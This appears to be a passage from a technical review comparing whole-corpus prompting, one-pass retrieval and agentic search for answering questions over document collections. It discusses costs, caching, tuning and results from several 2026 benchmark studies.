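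Small changes to a prompt can also lose the discount. Putting today's date at the top changes the prompt from its first line each day, and an edit to one manual means the model must process that manual and everything after it again. On GPT-5.6 and later, OpenAI's automatic setting saves the prompt up to the end of the latest message, which includes the question. The next question won't match, so the company using the model pays 1.25 times the normal price each time for a cache it never uses. To avoid this, the software has to mark the end of the manuals as the point where the saved text stops.

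Cached tokens still count toward rate limits. OpenAI's lowest paid tier allows 500,000 tokens a minute on GPT-5.4 mini, enough for two questions with whole-corpus prompting or 59 with semantic retrieval.

Agents benefit from caching too, because each call resends the text of the earlier ones. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) measured cost savings of 41% to 80% on agent tasks across OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A comparison that applies the caching discount to whole-corpus prompting should apply it to the agent as well.

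### Indexing costs and the number of questions

Retrieval has a one-time cost for building the index. If that cost is F, the running cost per question is c, and the company asks N questions before it has to rebuild the index, the average cost per question is:

F/N + c

For ordinary embedding search, F is tiny. Hamilton and colleagues used an embedding model that costs $0.02 per million tokens, so indexing the three manuals cost about half a cent. They left this and other search fees out of their totals. OpenAI's hosted file search costs another quarter of a cent per search, which would raise the $0.0070 by about a third.

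F matters more when a model has to process the documents in advance. *Beyond the Context Window* (Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit, 2026) tested a system that extracts short facts from a long conversation and later searches only those facts. For conversations of about 101,600 tokens, extraction cost $0.0435 and each question cost $0.0013. With caching, sending the full conversation cost $0.0265 for the first question and about $0.0036 for each later one. The fact system became cheaper overall at the tenth question, and would have been cheaper from the second without the caching discount.

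It also answered only 49.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 82.4% for the full conversation. The cost formula carries over to the manuals, but the accuracy gap doesn't, because this system compresses text far more than ordinary retrieval does.

Engineering time can outweigh all of these costs. Suppose setting up retrieval for the three manuals costs $3,000 in engineering time. At the uncached prices for GPT-5.4 mini, retrieval saves 18 cents per question and recovers that cost after about 17,000 questions. With perfect caching, retrieval saves 1.2 cents per question and recovers the cost after about 246,000 questions.

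### How much tuning each arm received

One-pass retrieval has many settings, and they interact. Small chunks, for example, need a larger top-k to supply the same evidence. Strand and colleagues let their programs choose among 4 chunk sizes, 13 embedding models, 5 reranking options, 35 language models and several other settings. These make more than a million combinations, although some aren't allowed.

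They also built a pipeline from the top-rated option for each part, without testing any combinations. The table compares its accuracy with that of pipelines chosen after 30 trials. The programs used 100 questions to choose the settings and 300 other questions for the final scores. The figures are averages over ten repeats.

| Benchmark | Top-rated parts, no trials | Best of 30 random trials | Best of 30 model-guided trials |
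|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 70.2% | 77.4% | 82.5% |
| MuSiQue | 25.4% | 27.0% | 33.0% |
| MultiHop-RAG | 54.4% | 70.6% | 79.0% |

On MultiHop-RAG, 30 random tuning trials added 16 points, about twice whole-corpus prompting's lead on the machine manuals. Some of that gain came from switching to a language model that suited the task better, so tuning with a fixed model might add less. Still, a default pipeline may lose to a carefully tuned one only because nobody tuned it.

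Whole-corpus prompting has fewer settings, but they can matter just as much. When Banerjee and colleagues stopped asking for citations, GPT-OSS-120B gained 21 points with the long prompt. A tester who tries ten prompts for retrieval should therefore try ten for whole-corpus prompting too. At Hamilton and colleagues' uncached prices on mini, though, 30 trials of 100 questions would cost about $560 for whole-corpus prompting and $21 for semantic retrieval.

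Tuning on the test questions inflates the score, because the best-scoring setting wins partly by luck. If 30 settings all had a true accuracy of 70%, the best score on 100 questions could easily be several points higher. Hamilton and colleagues chose search methods that had already done well on the same benchmark. This may have helped retrieval slightly, so it can't explain why whole-corpus prompting won. They didn't report trying other chunk sizes for retrieval or other prompts for either method.

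Very small tuning sets are close to useless. In *BudgetBench* (2026), changing the chunk size raised a small model's accuracy from 50% to 60%, but on only ten questions, so the gain was one more correct answer. A report should state how many chunk sizes, values of k and prompts were tried for each arm, and on which questions.

### Reasoning effort

Many models can write out reasoning before they answer, and a setting controls how much. GPT-5.4 mini has five levels, from "none", the default, to "xhigh". Vendors usually bill reasoning as output, which costs six times as much as input on GPT-5.4 mini. A count of tokens read leaves reasoning out, so two arms can appear to cost the same even when one reasons far longer.

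The costs Hamilton and colleagues report allow for only about 130 output tokens per whole-corpus answer on mini, so the model probably did little or no reasoning. Adding 2,000 tokens of reasoning would cost 0.9 cents, which would more than double the cost of a retrieval answer but raise the uncached cost of a whole-corpus answer by only 5%. A retrieval answer could include nearly 40,000 tokens of reasoning for the price of one uncached whole-corpus answer.

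More reasoning can help a model use the passages it has, though it can't supply a passage that search missed. In the SagaScale test, turning reasoning on raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score by about four points with either method. Turning it on for only one method would have shifted the gap between them by about the same amount.

Agents can use this hidden budget at every step. McCleary and Ghawaly (2026), in *Quantifying the Accuracy and Cost Impact of Design Decisions*, capped the number of searches and the number of tokens the model could write, and showed the model how much of its budget remained. Across six models and three benchmarks, allowing more searches improved accuracy only up to a small limit. A higher token limit helped most on questions like HotpotQA's, where the model must combine facts from different passages.

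## Agentic retrieval compared with both on the same questions

With the same model, agents usually answer more questions correctly than one-pass retrieval. The evidence that they beat whole-corpus prompting is much weaker, because most tests used more text than the prompt could hold. When the text did fit, the two methods scored about the same on a mixed set of questions, but results on counting questions depended on the model.

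### Five benchmarks with GPT-5

In *Coding Agents are Effective Long-Context Processors*, Cao, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested long prompts, one-pass retrieval and agents with the same model, GPT-5, on 200 questions from each of five benchmarks. Their main agent was Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It got the path to a folder or file and could run terminal commands and write Python programs, but had no search index. They also tested a simpler search agent that could only query an embedding index and open documents.

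The benchmarks have very different kinds of questions. BrowseComp-Plus has research questions whose clues lie in several of its 100,000 web documents. One asks for a professional gamer whose game came from a company with a founder married to a parenting expert. OOLONG has counting and sorting questions that depend on nearly every line of a long text, such as which user wrote the largest number of contradictory pairs among 1,772 sentence pairs. LongBench-v2 has multiple-choice questions about documents, dialogues, tables and code. Natural Questions has questions answered by short facts from Wikipedia.

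| Method | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG, synthetic | OOLONG, real | LongBench-v2 | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long prompt | 20.0 | 59.2 | 22.5 | 61.0 | 27.0 |
| One-pass retrieval | 65.0 | 45.5 | 13.4 | 50.5 | 47.0 |
| Search agent | 72.5 | 31.4 | 19.1 | 59.0 | 49.0 |
| Codex | 88.5 | 71.8 | 33.7 | 61.5 | 56.0 |

On BrowseComp-Plus, Codex scored 68.5 points higher than the long prompt, but the prompt held only a random sample of 100,000 tokens from a collection of about 750 million. That is about 13 of the collection's 100,000 documents. A question has six evidence documents on average, so fewer than one prompt in a thousand would contain even one of them. The long prompt's 20% is in effect a closed-book score, and Cao and colleagues attribute it to answers the model had seen in training. The same applies to the 27% on Natural Questions, so neither figure measures how well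 a model reads a long prompt.

The other three rows in the BrowseComp-Plus column are pool-matched, since each method could search every document. The search agent answered 15 more questions than one-pass retrieval, and Codex answered 32 more than the search agent. Codex also cost the most, at 70 cents per question, compared with 24 cents for the search agent and 11 cents for one-pass retrieval.

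Memory probably helped Codex too. In the published record of the gamer question, Codex's first search includes "Riot Games" and "Brandon Beck", names that aren't in the question. The model seems to have guessed the company, then used the files to find the founder's wife and, through her, the player. One-pass retrieval has no way to use a guess like that.

LongBench-v2 is the best column for comparing Codex with a long prompt, because its texts average 188,000 tokens and most of them fit. Codex scored 61.5 and the long prompt 61.0, a difference of one question. So Codex's large lead disappeared on the one benchmark where the model could read most of the texts whole. The benchmarks also ask different kinds of question, so whether the texts fit may not be the only reason. With only 200 questions, the comparison is also imprecise. If the two methods disagreed on a quarter of the questions, as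 whole-corpus prompting and retrieval did on the machine manuals, a true gap of five points in either direction could easily produce this result.

Codex cost 13 cents per question on LongBench-v2, compared with 43 cents for the long prompt, so it probably read only parts of many texts. A company that asks many questions about the same manuals could narrow the cost gap with caching. One-pass retrieval cost 2.4 cents and scored about ten points lower than either, but it supplied only ten 300-word chunks, or about 4,000 tokens.

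The OOLONG columns are less reliable evidence against long prompts. The texts average 536,000 tokens in the synthetic set and 385,000 in the real one. For any text over 200,000 tokens, Cao and colleagues had GPT-5 read windows of 200,000 tokens, each overlapping the last by 50,000, and combine its replies. A text of 536,000 tokens needs four windows, and 28% of it appears in two of them. A model that counts correctly in every window and adds up the results will therefore overcount unless it corrects for the overlap. A numerical answer that is off by n scores 0.75^n, so one that is off by ten scores 0.06.

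Codex avoided this problem by writing programs. For the question about contradictory sentence pairs, it wrote a script to search for words such as "no", "not" and "never", then checked some results and added more patterns. This test for contradiction is crude, but it can still identify the right user if the errors are spread evenly across users. The search agent could not run programs, and on the synthetic set it scored 14 points lower than one-pass retrieval.

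### The same text in a prompt or in a file

Zhang and colleagues tested long prompts against agents more directly in their work on recursive language models, which store the text in a program variable and examine it with code.

The main model's context window fills slowly because each step adds only a short piece of printed output. If the window holds K tokens and each step adds at most c, the model can take about K/c steps. With GPT-5's limit of 272,000 tokens and 5,000 tokens per step, the model can take 54 steps. Each step can start any number of calls to a language model.

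Recursion depth determines what those calls can do. At depth 0, the code can't call a model. At depth 1, it can call an ordinary model. At depth 2 or more, the model it calls gets its own variable and can write code that makes further calls. In the tests below, GPT-5 was the main model and GPT-5 mini handled the calls.

The test set had 150 BrowseComp-Plus questions, each with 1,000 documents that included all those needed to answer it. It also had 50 OOLONG tasks, the code questions from LongBench-v2, and 20 OOLONG-Pairs tasks, which ask for every pair of entries that meets some condition. An asterisk marks runs in which at least some inputs were too long.

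| Method, all with GPT-5 | Code questions | BrowseComp-Plus, 1,000 documents | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text length in tokens | 23,000 to 4.2 million | 6 to 11 million | 131,000 | 32,000 |
| Model alone, text in prompt | 24.0* | 0.0* | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Agent with BM25 search | 22.0* | 51.0 | 38.0 | 24.7 |
| Agent that summarizes as it reads | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| OpenCode, text in prompt | 18.0* | 0.0* | 32.0 | 3.1 |
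| OpenCode, text in file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive model, depth 0 | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Recursive model, depth 1 | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Recursive model, depth 3 | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

GPT-5 alone scored zero on BrowseComp-Plus because the input was too long: a thousand documents come to at least 6 million tokens, more than 20 times what GPT-5 accepts. On the code questions, some texts fit and others didn't, so its score of 24.0 combines both cases. That score is about what blind guessing among four options would give, so it doesn't measure how well GPT-5 reads code.

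On OOLONG-Pairs, by contrast, the near-zero score is a real failure, since 32,000 tokens fit easily in the context window. A set of n entries has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or 19,900 for 200 entries. A model that reads the text once can't check them all reliably, but a program can if it has a label for each entry. OpenCode had the text in a file and could write programs, yet it scored only 4.8, while the recursive model reached 58.0 at depth 1. Zhang and colleagues observed that, without model calls, the code had to classify entries by keywords.

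The cleanest comparison in the table is between the two rows for OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. Both runs used the same model and the same texts, and differed only in whether the text was in the prompt or in a file. On BrowseComp-Plus, using a file raised the score from 0 to 94, which shows that a file removes the length limit. On OOLONG, the text also fit in the prompt, but using a file still raised the score from 32 to 52.

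However, GPT-5 alone scored 44 on OOLONG, 12 points more than OpenCode with the same text in its prompt. The agent software evidently made a long prompt work worse than a single plain request did. Measured against whole-corpus prompting proper, the file version's lead on OOLONG is 8 points, equal to four of the 50 tasks. Other models gave mixed results:

| Model and agent, on OOLONG | Model alone | Agent, text in prompt | Agent, text in file |
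|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, OpenCode | 44.0 | 32.0 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B, OpenCode | 36.0 | 36.0 | 24.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Code | not tested | 40.2 | 48.0 |

Qwen3-Coder scored 12 points lower with the text in a file than with the text in its prompt. With 50 tasks per cell, chance could explain gaps of this size in either direction. The difference in cost is clearer, as Claude Code cost $0.98 per OOLONG task with the text in a file and $3.43 with the text in its prompt, because the agent resends its prompt at every step.

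### Deeper recursion

For GPT-5, more recursion helped on OOLONG-Pairs and made little difference elsewhere. For Qwen3-Coder, increasing the recursion depth from 1 to 2 raised the BrowseComp-Plus score from 44.7 to 68.0 but lowered the OOLONG score from 48.0 to 26.0. Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen3-Coder often wrote code with syntax errors, and such errors can occur at each extra level.

In *Think, But Don't Overthink*, Wang (2026) repeated part of the experiment with two other open-weight models and found that depth 2 never beat depth 1. The test included OOLONG and a simple task of finding one number hidden in unrelated text.

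| Task | Model | Model alone | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden number | DeepSeek v3.2 | 100.0 | 85.0 | 70.0 |
| Hidden number | Kimi K2 | 100.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| OOLONG | DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.0 | 42.1 | 33.7 |
| OOLONG | Kimi K2 | 86.6 | 60.0 | 55.0 |

Each figure comes from one run of 20 questions, so the drops from depth 1 to depth 2 amount to three questions at most. Greater depth clearly takes more time, though. On the hidden-number task, DeepSeek took 3.6 seconds alone, 89 seconds at depth 1 and 345 seconds at depth 2.

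DeepSeek's zero on OOLONG is also misleading. According to Wang's notes, the model had found the answers but wrapped them in long explanations, and the scoring program accepted only a fixed format. We can therefore learn little about reading long texts from its 42-point gain at depth 1. Kimi K2's result is more informative. The model scored 26.6 points higher alone than at depth 1, a difference equivalent to five questions, on texts of at most 65,536 tokens. Some of that loss was also due to formatting, because in the recursive setup Kimi sometimes returned a line of code instead of the answer.

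The hidden-number task may itself have been faulty. Wang prints one question as asking for "the special magic numbers for unknown", which looks like a template with the name left out. A model with the full text in its prompt could still notice the only sentence about a magic number, but code that searched for "unknown" would find nothing useful. DeepSeek at depth 2 answered this question with the magic numbers of nuclear physics. If the other questions also lacked a name, the test penalized the recursive setup for a defect in the questions.

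### Repairing software

Raju, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing*, also compared an agent with a long prompt, using 100 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports with tests that check the repair. With a simple agent that works through terminal commands, GPT-5 nano fixed 31%. It fixed none when given a single prompt of 64,000 tokens for each bug, even though the prompt included every file that the correct repair changes.

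The long prompt had an advantage here, because the agent had to find those files itself. Raju and colleagues conclude that agents succeed by breaking the work into short steps. The agents' full records were mostly under 20,000 to 30,000 tokens, and successful runs tended to be shorter than failed ones. They note that hard bugs may need longer runs, so length may not have caused the failures.

The two arms also had different tasks. The model with the long prompt had to write a patch, a list of changes with exact line numbers, in one attempt. Many patches had wrong line numbers or named files that didn't exist. An agent can edit a file directly, run the program and correct its mistakes. The study needed another arm, with only the relevant files in a short prompt, to separate the effect of prompt length from the effect of the task. If GPT-5 nano had failed there too, prompt length would not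 have been the main problem.

GPT-5 nano is also the only model tested both as an agent and with the long prompt. Qwen3-Coder-30B fixed 7% from the long prompt but has no agent score. Both models are small, and answering a question about a document collection doesn't require writing a patch, so the 31-point gap can't be used to estimate the gap on the torque question.

### Books and clinical trials with newer models

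GPT-5 dates from 2025. Several studies have since tested agents built on 2026 models, but they compare the agents with retrieval-augmented generation and leave out whole-corpus prompting.

In *Is Progressive Disclosure All You Need for Long-Context Agents?*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave agents one book at a time from ∞Bench. Some agents got only the book as a file, and others also got an index with a short description of each chapter. The retrieval system they were compared with combined several search methods with a reranker. With Qwen3.6-27B, the retrieval system scored lower than both kinds of agent on all three sets of questions, and the gap was widest where the model had to write its own answer. The records show that Codex in effect built its own retrieval by searching the book for names in the question and reading the passages around them. Agents without an index did much worse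 when they were given a folder of twenty books.

Lin, Low and colleagues (2026), in *The Last Mile of Coding Agents for Long-Document Tasks*, tested models current in late 2026 on 150 clinical trial protocols, which set out who may join a trial, what it measures and when each test takes place. The median protocol has 122 pages. The systems had to copy out all the eligibility criteria, list the trial's objectives with the measurements for each (its endpoints), or reproduce the table of planned activities.

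The same model ran as a coding agent and in a one-pass retrieval pipeline. The table gives F1 scores, where an item counts as correct only if it matches the expert's version, ignoring formatting.

| Model | Criteria, agent | Criteria, retrieval | Endpoints, agent | Endpoints, retrieval | Tables, agent | Tables, retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 87.8 | 31.9 | 65.0 | 46.9 | 86.8 | 51.5 |
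| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.1 | 72.8 | 63.6 | 50.3 | 83.7 | 44.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 87.0 | 49.5 | 67.4 | 38.5 | 86.0 | 31.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 86.4 | 59.8 | 63.9 | 44.7 | 74.7 | 25.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 86.9 | 65.3 | 64.6 | 46.7 | 83.9 | 27.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 80.2 | 53.7 | 58.5 | 42.3 | 47.5 | 15.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 67.1 | 45.5 | 46.7 | 42.0 | 32.5 | 16.7 |
| GPT-4o | 6.2 | 61.9 | 5.6 | 36.4 | 2.1 | 4.7 |

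Agents won with every model except GPT-4o, which dates from 2024 and mostly failed to produce usable output as an agent. Unlike a pipeline, an agent needs a model that can use its tools.

The size of the agent's lead is less certain than its direction. On eligibility criteria, GPT-6 Astra scored 31.9 with retrieval, less than half of GPT-5.6 Sol's score and far below GPT-4o's. The search step was presumably the same for all three, so missing passages are unlikely to explain the low score. GPT-6 Astra may have reworded or divided the criteria in a way that exact matching rejects. The agent's 56-point lead with that model is therefore probably due in large part to the form of the answers. Its 14-point lead with GPT-5.6 Sol is a more reliable estimate of its advantage.

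The answer key may also favour agents slightly. Claude Sonnet 4.6, running as an agent in Claude Code, drafted most of the reference answers. Experts then checked every field and corrected each draft against the protocol, but they may have kept the agent's way of dividing an item when another way was also acceptable.

Scanned pages are a smaller concern. For 40 of the 134 protocols in the criteria task, software could not properly extract the needed text from the file. A retrieval pipeline that scored zero on those 40 could reach at most 70.1 overall. GPT-5.6 Sol's pipeline reached 72.8, so it must have recovered something from them.

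Lin and colleagues also recorded which pages each agent opened, which is a form of coverage. The seven strongest agents opened at least 84.8% of the needed pages on every task, except in one case, where the figure was 72.4%. Opening more pages didn't bring better answers. Claude Opus 4.6 opened 96.0% of the pages with activity tables but scored only 54.7 on their contents, while GPT-6 Astra opened 84.8% and scored 86.8.

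Most errors in eligibility criteria came from copying. In 88% of the runs with a fault, the agent had found the section but changed its wording. Among otherwise nearly exact copies, 308 had a different number and 167 a different comparison, such as "more than 100 meters" for "at least 100 meters". In the activity tables, agents often put a mark under the wrong visit. For the technician, the equivalent would be an agent that opens the P-40 manual at the right page but reads the torque from the row above, an error that another search wouldn't correct.

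One task in the study asked for a structured timeline of each trial and covered only three protocols. Every agent opened at least 98.3% of the needed pages, but none recovered more than 23.2% of the planned visits (16 visits) with the correct codes. Retrieval with GPT-5.6 Sol recovered 40.6% (28 visits). Three protocols are too few to show which method is better, and a few unfamiliar codes could affect every visit in a protocol.

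At Anthropic's rate of about 400 tokens per page, the median protocol is about 49,000 tokens long and would have fitted in the prompt of any of these models. Also testing the models with the whole document in the prompt would have shown how much of the agents' lead comes from searching well and how much from having access to every page.

### Reading every document before answering

A search agent is poorly suited to aggregation questions because it can't tell whether it has found all the relevant documents. In *Realize What Matters*, Theologitis, Light and colleagues (2026) tested R3Con, an alternative in which a model reads every document for every question. The model writes a note on anything in each document that bears on the question. It then rereads each document alongside the notes on all the others, so it can use details that seemed irrelevant the first time. Next, it designs a table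 or other structure and fills it in from the documents. A coding agent then works out the answer from the completed structure.

The second reading helps the model connect information from manuals it reads separately. On the first pass, the note on the bottle washer's manual would mention the Kestrel P-40 pump, but the P-40 manual might seem irrelevant to a bottle washer. On the second pass, the model would already have the pump's name when it read the P-40 manual, so it could pick out the torque.

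On CorpusQA, the benchmark of questions about whole collections, R3Con beat the best of nine other systems by 19.9 points. On Loong, which asks models to compare, group and link evidence from several documents, it led by 8.4 points. The other systems included retrieval pipelines, recursive language models and coding agents, most of them running on the same small model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. With that model, R3Con also scored higher on CorpusQA than Claude Code with the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5, and cost less than a third as much. Theologitis and colleagues designed R3Con and may have tuned it more carefully than the other systems, but a 20-point lead is large to explain by tuning alone.

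R3Con reads each document three times per question. For the bottling company's 60 manuals, that is 1.8 million tokens, which would cost $18 at GPT-6 Astra's uncached input price, excluding the notes. The method is affordable only with a cheap model. It would be wasteful for looking up the washer's voltage, which one search can find, but it suits a count of all pumps that need more than 40 newton-metres because it reads every manual.

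## How tools, agent software and corpus size change an agent's score

In tests by Cao and colleagues, GPT-5 scored 16 points higher on BrowseComp-Plus when it ran in Codex than when it ran as a simple search agent. The model and the documents were the same, but the agents differed in their tools, their harness and how much they spent per question, so the gap doesn't show which difference helped. Several studies from 2026 change one part of an agent at a time, or nearly so.

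### Grep and embedding search in four harnesses

Sen and colleagues tested agents on 116 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark about a user's past chats with an assistant. One question asks how many weeks ago the user met an aunt and received a crystal chandelier. Each question has its own collection of 39 to 66 conversations, which the agent searched with either grep or embeddings.

The agents ran in four harnesses: Chronos, which came from the same research team, and the command-line agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. The harness either put search results straight into the conversation (inline) or wrote them to a file that the model had to open or search. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

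| Model | Harness | Embeddings, inline | Grep, inline | Embeddings, file | Grep, file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Chronos | 83.6 | 93.1 | 81.9 | 80.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 75.0 | 76.7 | 79.3 | 68.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Chronos | 76.7 | 83.6 | 81.9 | 83.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Code | 44.0 | 55.2 | 32.8 | 37.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | Chronos | 81.9 | 89.7 | 75.0 | 87.1 |
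| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 75.9 | 93.1 | 67.2 | 55.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Chronos | 82.8 | 91.4 | 76.7 | 79.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini CLI | 75.0 | 81.9 | 82.8 | 81.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Chronos | 62.9 | 86.2 | 72.4 | 85.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini CLI | 67.2 | 87.1 | 74.1 | 68.1 |

With inline results, grep beat embedding search in all ten rows, by 1.7 to 23.3 points and by 11.3 on average. With the same model and search tool, changing the harness moved the score by 0.9 to 32.7 points, and by 11.8 on average, so the harness mattered about as much as the tool. Haiku did better with embedding search in Chronos than with grep in Claude Code, although grep was the better tool in both harnesses.

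Writing results to a file lowered grep's average by 11.3 points but barely changed embedding search's average, so embedding search scored higher in five of the ten rows. The largest drop was in Codex with GPT-5.4, where grep fell from 93.1% to 55.2% on the same text. Sen and colleagues suggest that an agent can fail at the extra steps of finding, opening and combining files even when the search succeeds.

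The comparison in the table is less controlled than it looks. Chronos starts every run by showing the model the top 15 results of an embedding search, even in the runs labelled grep-only. It also adapts its instructions to the type of question. The questions suit grep too, because many ask for an exact date, count or preference, and software had already extracted dates and events from the chats into separate records. Sen and colleagues don't claim that grep is better in general.

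A second experiment varied the number of conversations. Its largest setting is nominally the same as the inline setting above, but some scores are very different. Opus in Claude Code scored 94.0% with grep, compared with 76.7% in the earlier experiment, a difference of 20 questions out of 116. Haiku in Chronos scored 83.6% with grep both times, but its score with embedding search rose from 76.7% to 87.9%, so embedding search went from below grep to above it. Chance is unlikely to change 20 answers, so something in the set-up probably differed.

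The second experiment is also weak evidence of how well grep works with more text. In its grep results, Opus in Chronos scores exactly 3.1 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.5 points above Flash-Lite at all five sizes. Separate runs would almost never produce such constant gaps. Some of the scores, such as 86.6%, also don't correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 116.

A comparison of search tools can also change the model, which is easy to overlook. In *LMEB* (2026), a benchmark for searching stored memories, an agent with grep ranked the relevant memories higher than embedding search did, from the same candidates. But the agent ran on DeepSeek V4 Flash, which is far larger than the embedding models, and it could take 12 to 16 turns per query, so the result is weak evidence that grep itself is the better search tool.

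### What the model sees after a search

The drop with files suggests that the form of the results matters. *RIT-RAG* (Pulivarthi, Biswal and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly by comparing two agents with the same model, search engine and limit of ten tool calls. The ordinary agent received the text of the best-matching chunks. The other received an outline showing which sections contained matches, with the headings above them, and then chose sections to read.

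The outline raised accuracy by 4.5 to 10.5 points on customer-support questions and by 2.4 to 3.5 points on questions about research papers, depending on the model. On the research papers, Claude Haiku 4.5 read less of the gold evidence with the outline (80.6% against 85.5%), but 47.9% of what it read was relevant, compared with 17.3% for the ordinary agent. The gain there evidently came from reading less irrelevant text.

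The two agents also differed in other ways. Each outline drew on the top 200 chunks and, for most collections, included a summary and keywords for each section. Some of the gain may come from this extra information. On the three smaller collections, questions cost 5.7 to 13.3 cents with the outline and 1.3 to 6.3 cents without it.

### From a thousand documents to half a million

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *BM25 Wins at Scale*, measured how agents and one-pass retrieval respond to a growing collection. They used 500 questions about a fictional company with wiki pages, e-mails, chats and support tickets. The smallest collection has 1,144 documents, including all the gold documents and several hundred chosen because they are easy to mistake for gold ones. They kept the questions and gold evidence the same while adding background documents in 27 steps, up to a total of 511,959, about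 450 times as many.

One-pass retrieval gave the model the five chunks ranked highest by BM25 or by embeddings. The file agent had no index. It could list a folder, search for an exact string and read a file. All the systems used Qwen3.6-27B. Each answer's score was the percentage of required facts it contained, or zero if the judge found that it contradicted the gold answer or missed the main point.

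The study covers 28 sizes in all, but Wang and colleagues scored the file agent at only eight of them.

| Documents | Tokens | File agent | BM25 | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,144 | 1.7 million | 77.4 | 74.7 | 58.1 |
| 2,254 | 3.0 million | 75.4 | 71.4 | 55.7 |
| 6,980 | 8.5 million | 69.9 | 70.1 | 51.0 |
| 21,614 | 25.6 million | 62.6 | 64.9 | 44.2 |
| 42,587 | 50.2 million | 58.9 | 61.2 | 40.7 |
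| 66,932 | 78.6 million | 56.7 | 59.5 | 38.1 |
| 131,876 | 154.7 million | 50.9 | 55.2 | 36.0 |
| 511,959 | 600.8 million | 30.7 | 50.5 | 29.9 |

With the smallest corpus, the agent led BM25 by 2.7 points, which is within the margin of error, and used 226,000 tokens per question, 39 times as many as BM25. BM25 overtakes the agent when the corpus is between 3.0 and 8.5 million tokens. It is 0.2 points ahead at 8.5 million, although Wang and colleagues put the crossover at roughly 10 million.

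BM25's lead then stays below five points up to 155 million tokens. The 20-point gap appears only at the largest size. The table has no agent score between those two sizes, so it can't show whether the agent's score fell steadily or suddenly. The bottling company's manuals total 600,000 tokens, well below the smallest collection in the study, so these results don't suggest that a file agent would struggle with them.

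### Running out of budget

The file agent could make at most 80 model calls per question. It reached this limit on fewer than 7% of questions at every corpus size up to 42,587 documents, but on 15% at 131,876 documents and 31% at the largest size.

A higher limit would probably not have closed the gap. The agent averaged 30.7 overall, so its average on the 69% of questions it finished was at most 30.7 / 0.69 = 44.5, and that assumes it scored zero on the rest. Even if more calls had raised the unfinished questions to the same average, the agent would still have been at least six points behind BM25. The unfinished questions were probably harder than average, so the real benefit would be smaller.

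Limits can matter more in other tests. When Theologitis and colleagues compared their own system with a coding agent on CorpusQA, the agent often needed more than its default limit of 20 steps in early trials, so they raised the limit to 60. Had they kept the default, part of their system's lead would have come from the limit. A report should therefore give each agent's limit and how often the agent reached it.

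### BM25 as the agent's search tool

Wang and colleagues also replaced the file tools with BM25 search and kept the model, the harness and the 80-call limit. They adapted the instructions to the new tool and had the agent use the unchanged question as its first query, so it started with the same five chunks that one-pass BM25 would supply. This test used 150 of the 500 questions.

| System | Score, 1,144 documents | Score, 511,959 documents | Gold documents found, largest size | Tokens per question, largest size |
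|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-pass BM25 | 81.3 | 54.8 | 65.6% | 5,800 |
| File agent | 87.1 | 36.9 | 36.8% | 895,000 |
| Agent with BM25 | 90.1 | 69.4 | 72.4% | 101,000 |

At the largest corpus size, switching to BM25 search raised the agent's score by 32.5 points and cut its token use by almost 90%. The agent with BM25 also beat one-pass BM25 by 14.6 points, so further searches helped once the search tool ranked the whole collection.

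The file agent mainly struggled to find documents. It found at least one gold document for only 39.0% of the questions, against 78.0% for the agent with BM25. On the questions where it found one, it scored 85.9. One-pass BM25 scored 73.8 on the questions where it found one, although the file agent's questions may have been easier.

The file tools were very limited. The search tool accepted only a fixed string and returned at most 30 file paths. In half a million documents, a common word matches thousands of files, and the relevant one may not be among the 30. The read tool showed only the first 8,000 characters of a file. A coding agent with a full terminal can combine search terms, count matches and read any part of a file. The sharp drop in score at the largest corpus size is therefore good evidence against these tools but weaker evidence against file search in general.

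Pulivarthi and colleagues provide further evidence that an agent can handle a large collection if its search tool ranks the results. On 2.84 million web pages of product documentation, their ordinary agent answered 73.5% to 77.0% of 317 generated questions correctly, depending on the model. One-pass retrieval with the same search engine scored 43.2% to 57.4%.

### Why Codex did well on a larger collection

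The results of Cao and colleagues seem to contradict this decline. Codex beat one-pass retrieval by more than 20 points on a collection of about 750 million tokens, even though it had no search index. The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the conflict, so this result alone does not show that coding agents can search files at any scale. Tests by Wang and colleagues bear on some of those differences.

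The most obvious difference is the model. Codex ran on GPT-5, which can write better searches than Qwen3.6-27B and was probably trained on some facts about the real people and companies in BrowseComp-Plus. The larger study used a fictional company that was not in the model's training data, so its agent had to find every fact it needed.

The Codex software alone doesn't explain the result. At the smallest size, three harnesses ran the same Qwen model over the same raw files for the same 150 questions:

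| System | Score |
|---|---|
| File agent, harness by Wang and colleagues | 86.3 |
| File agent, Pi | 82.3 |
| File agent, Codex | 43.9 |
| One-pass BM25 | 82.1 |

Codex scored about half as much as the other two harnesses. A likely cause is a poor match with Qwen, since each harness kept its own stopping rule and OpenAI develops Codex alongside its own models. The harness also determined whether an agent beat BM25, as the agent in Pi, an open coding agent, only matched it.

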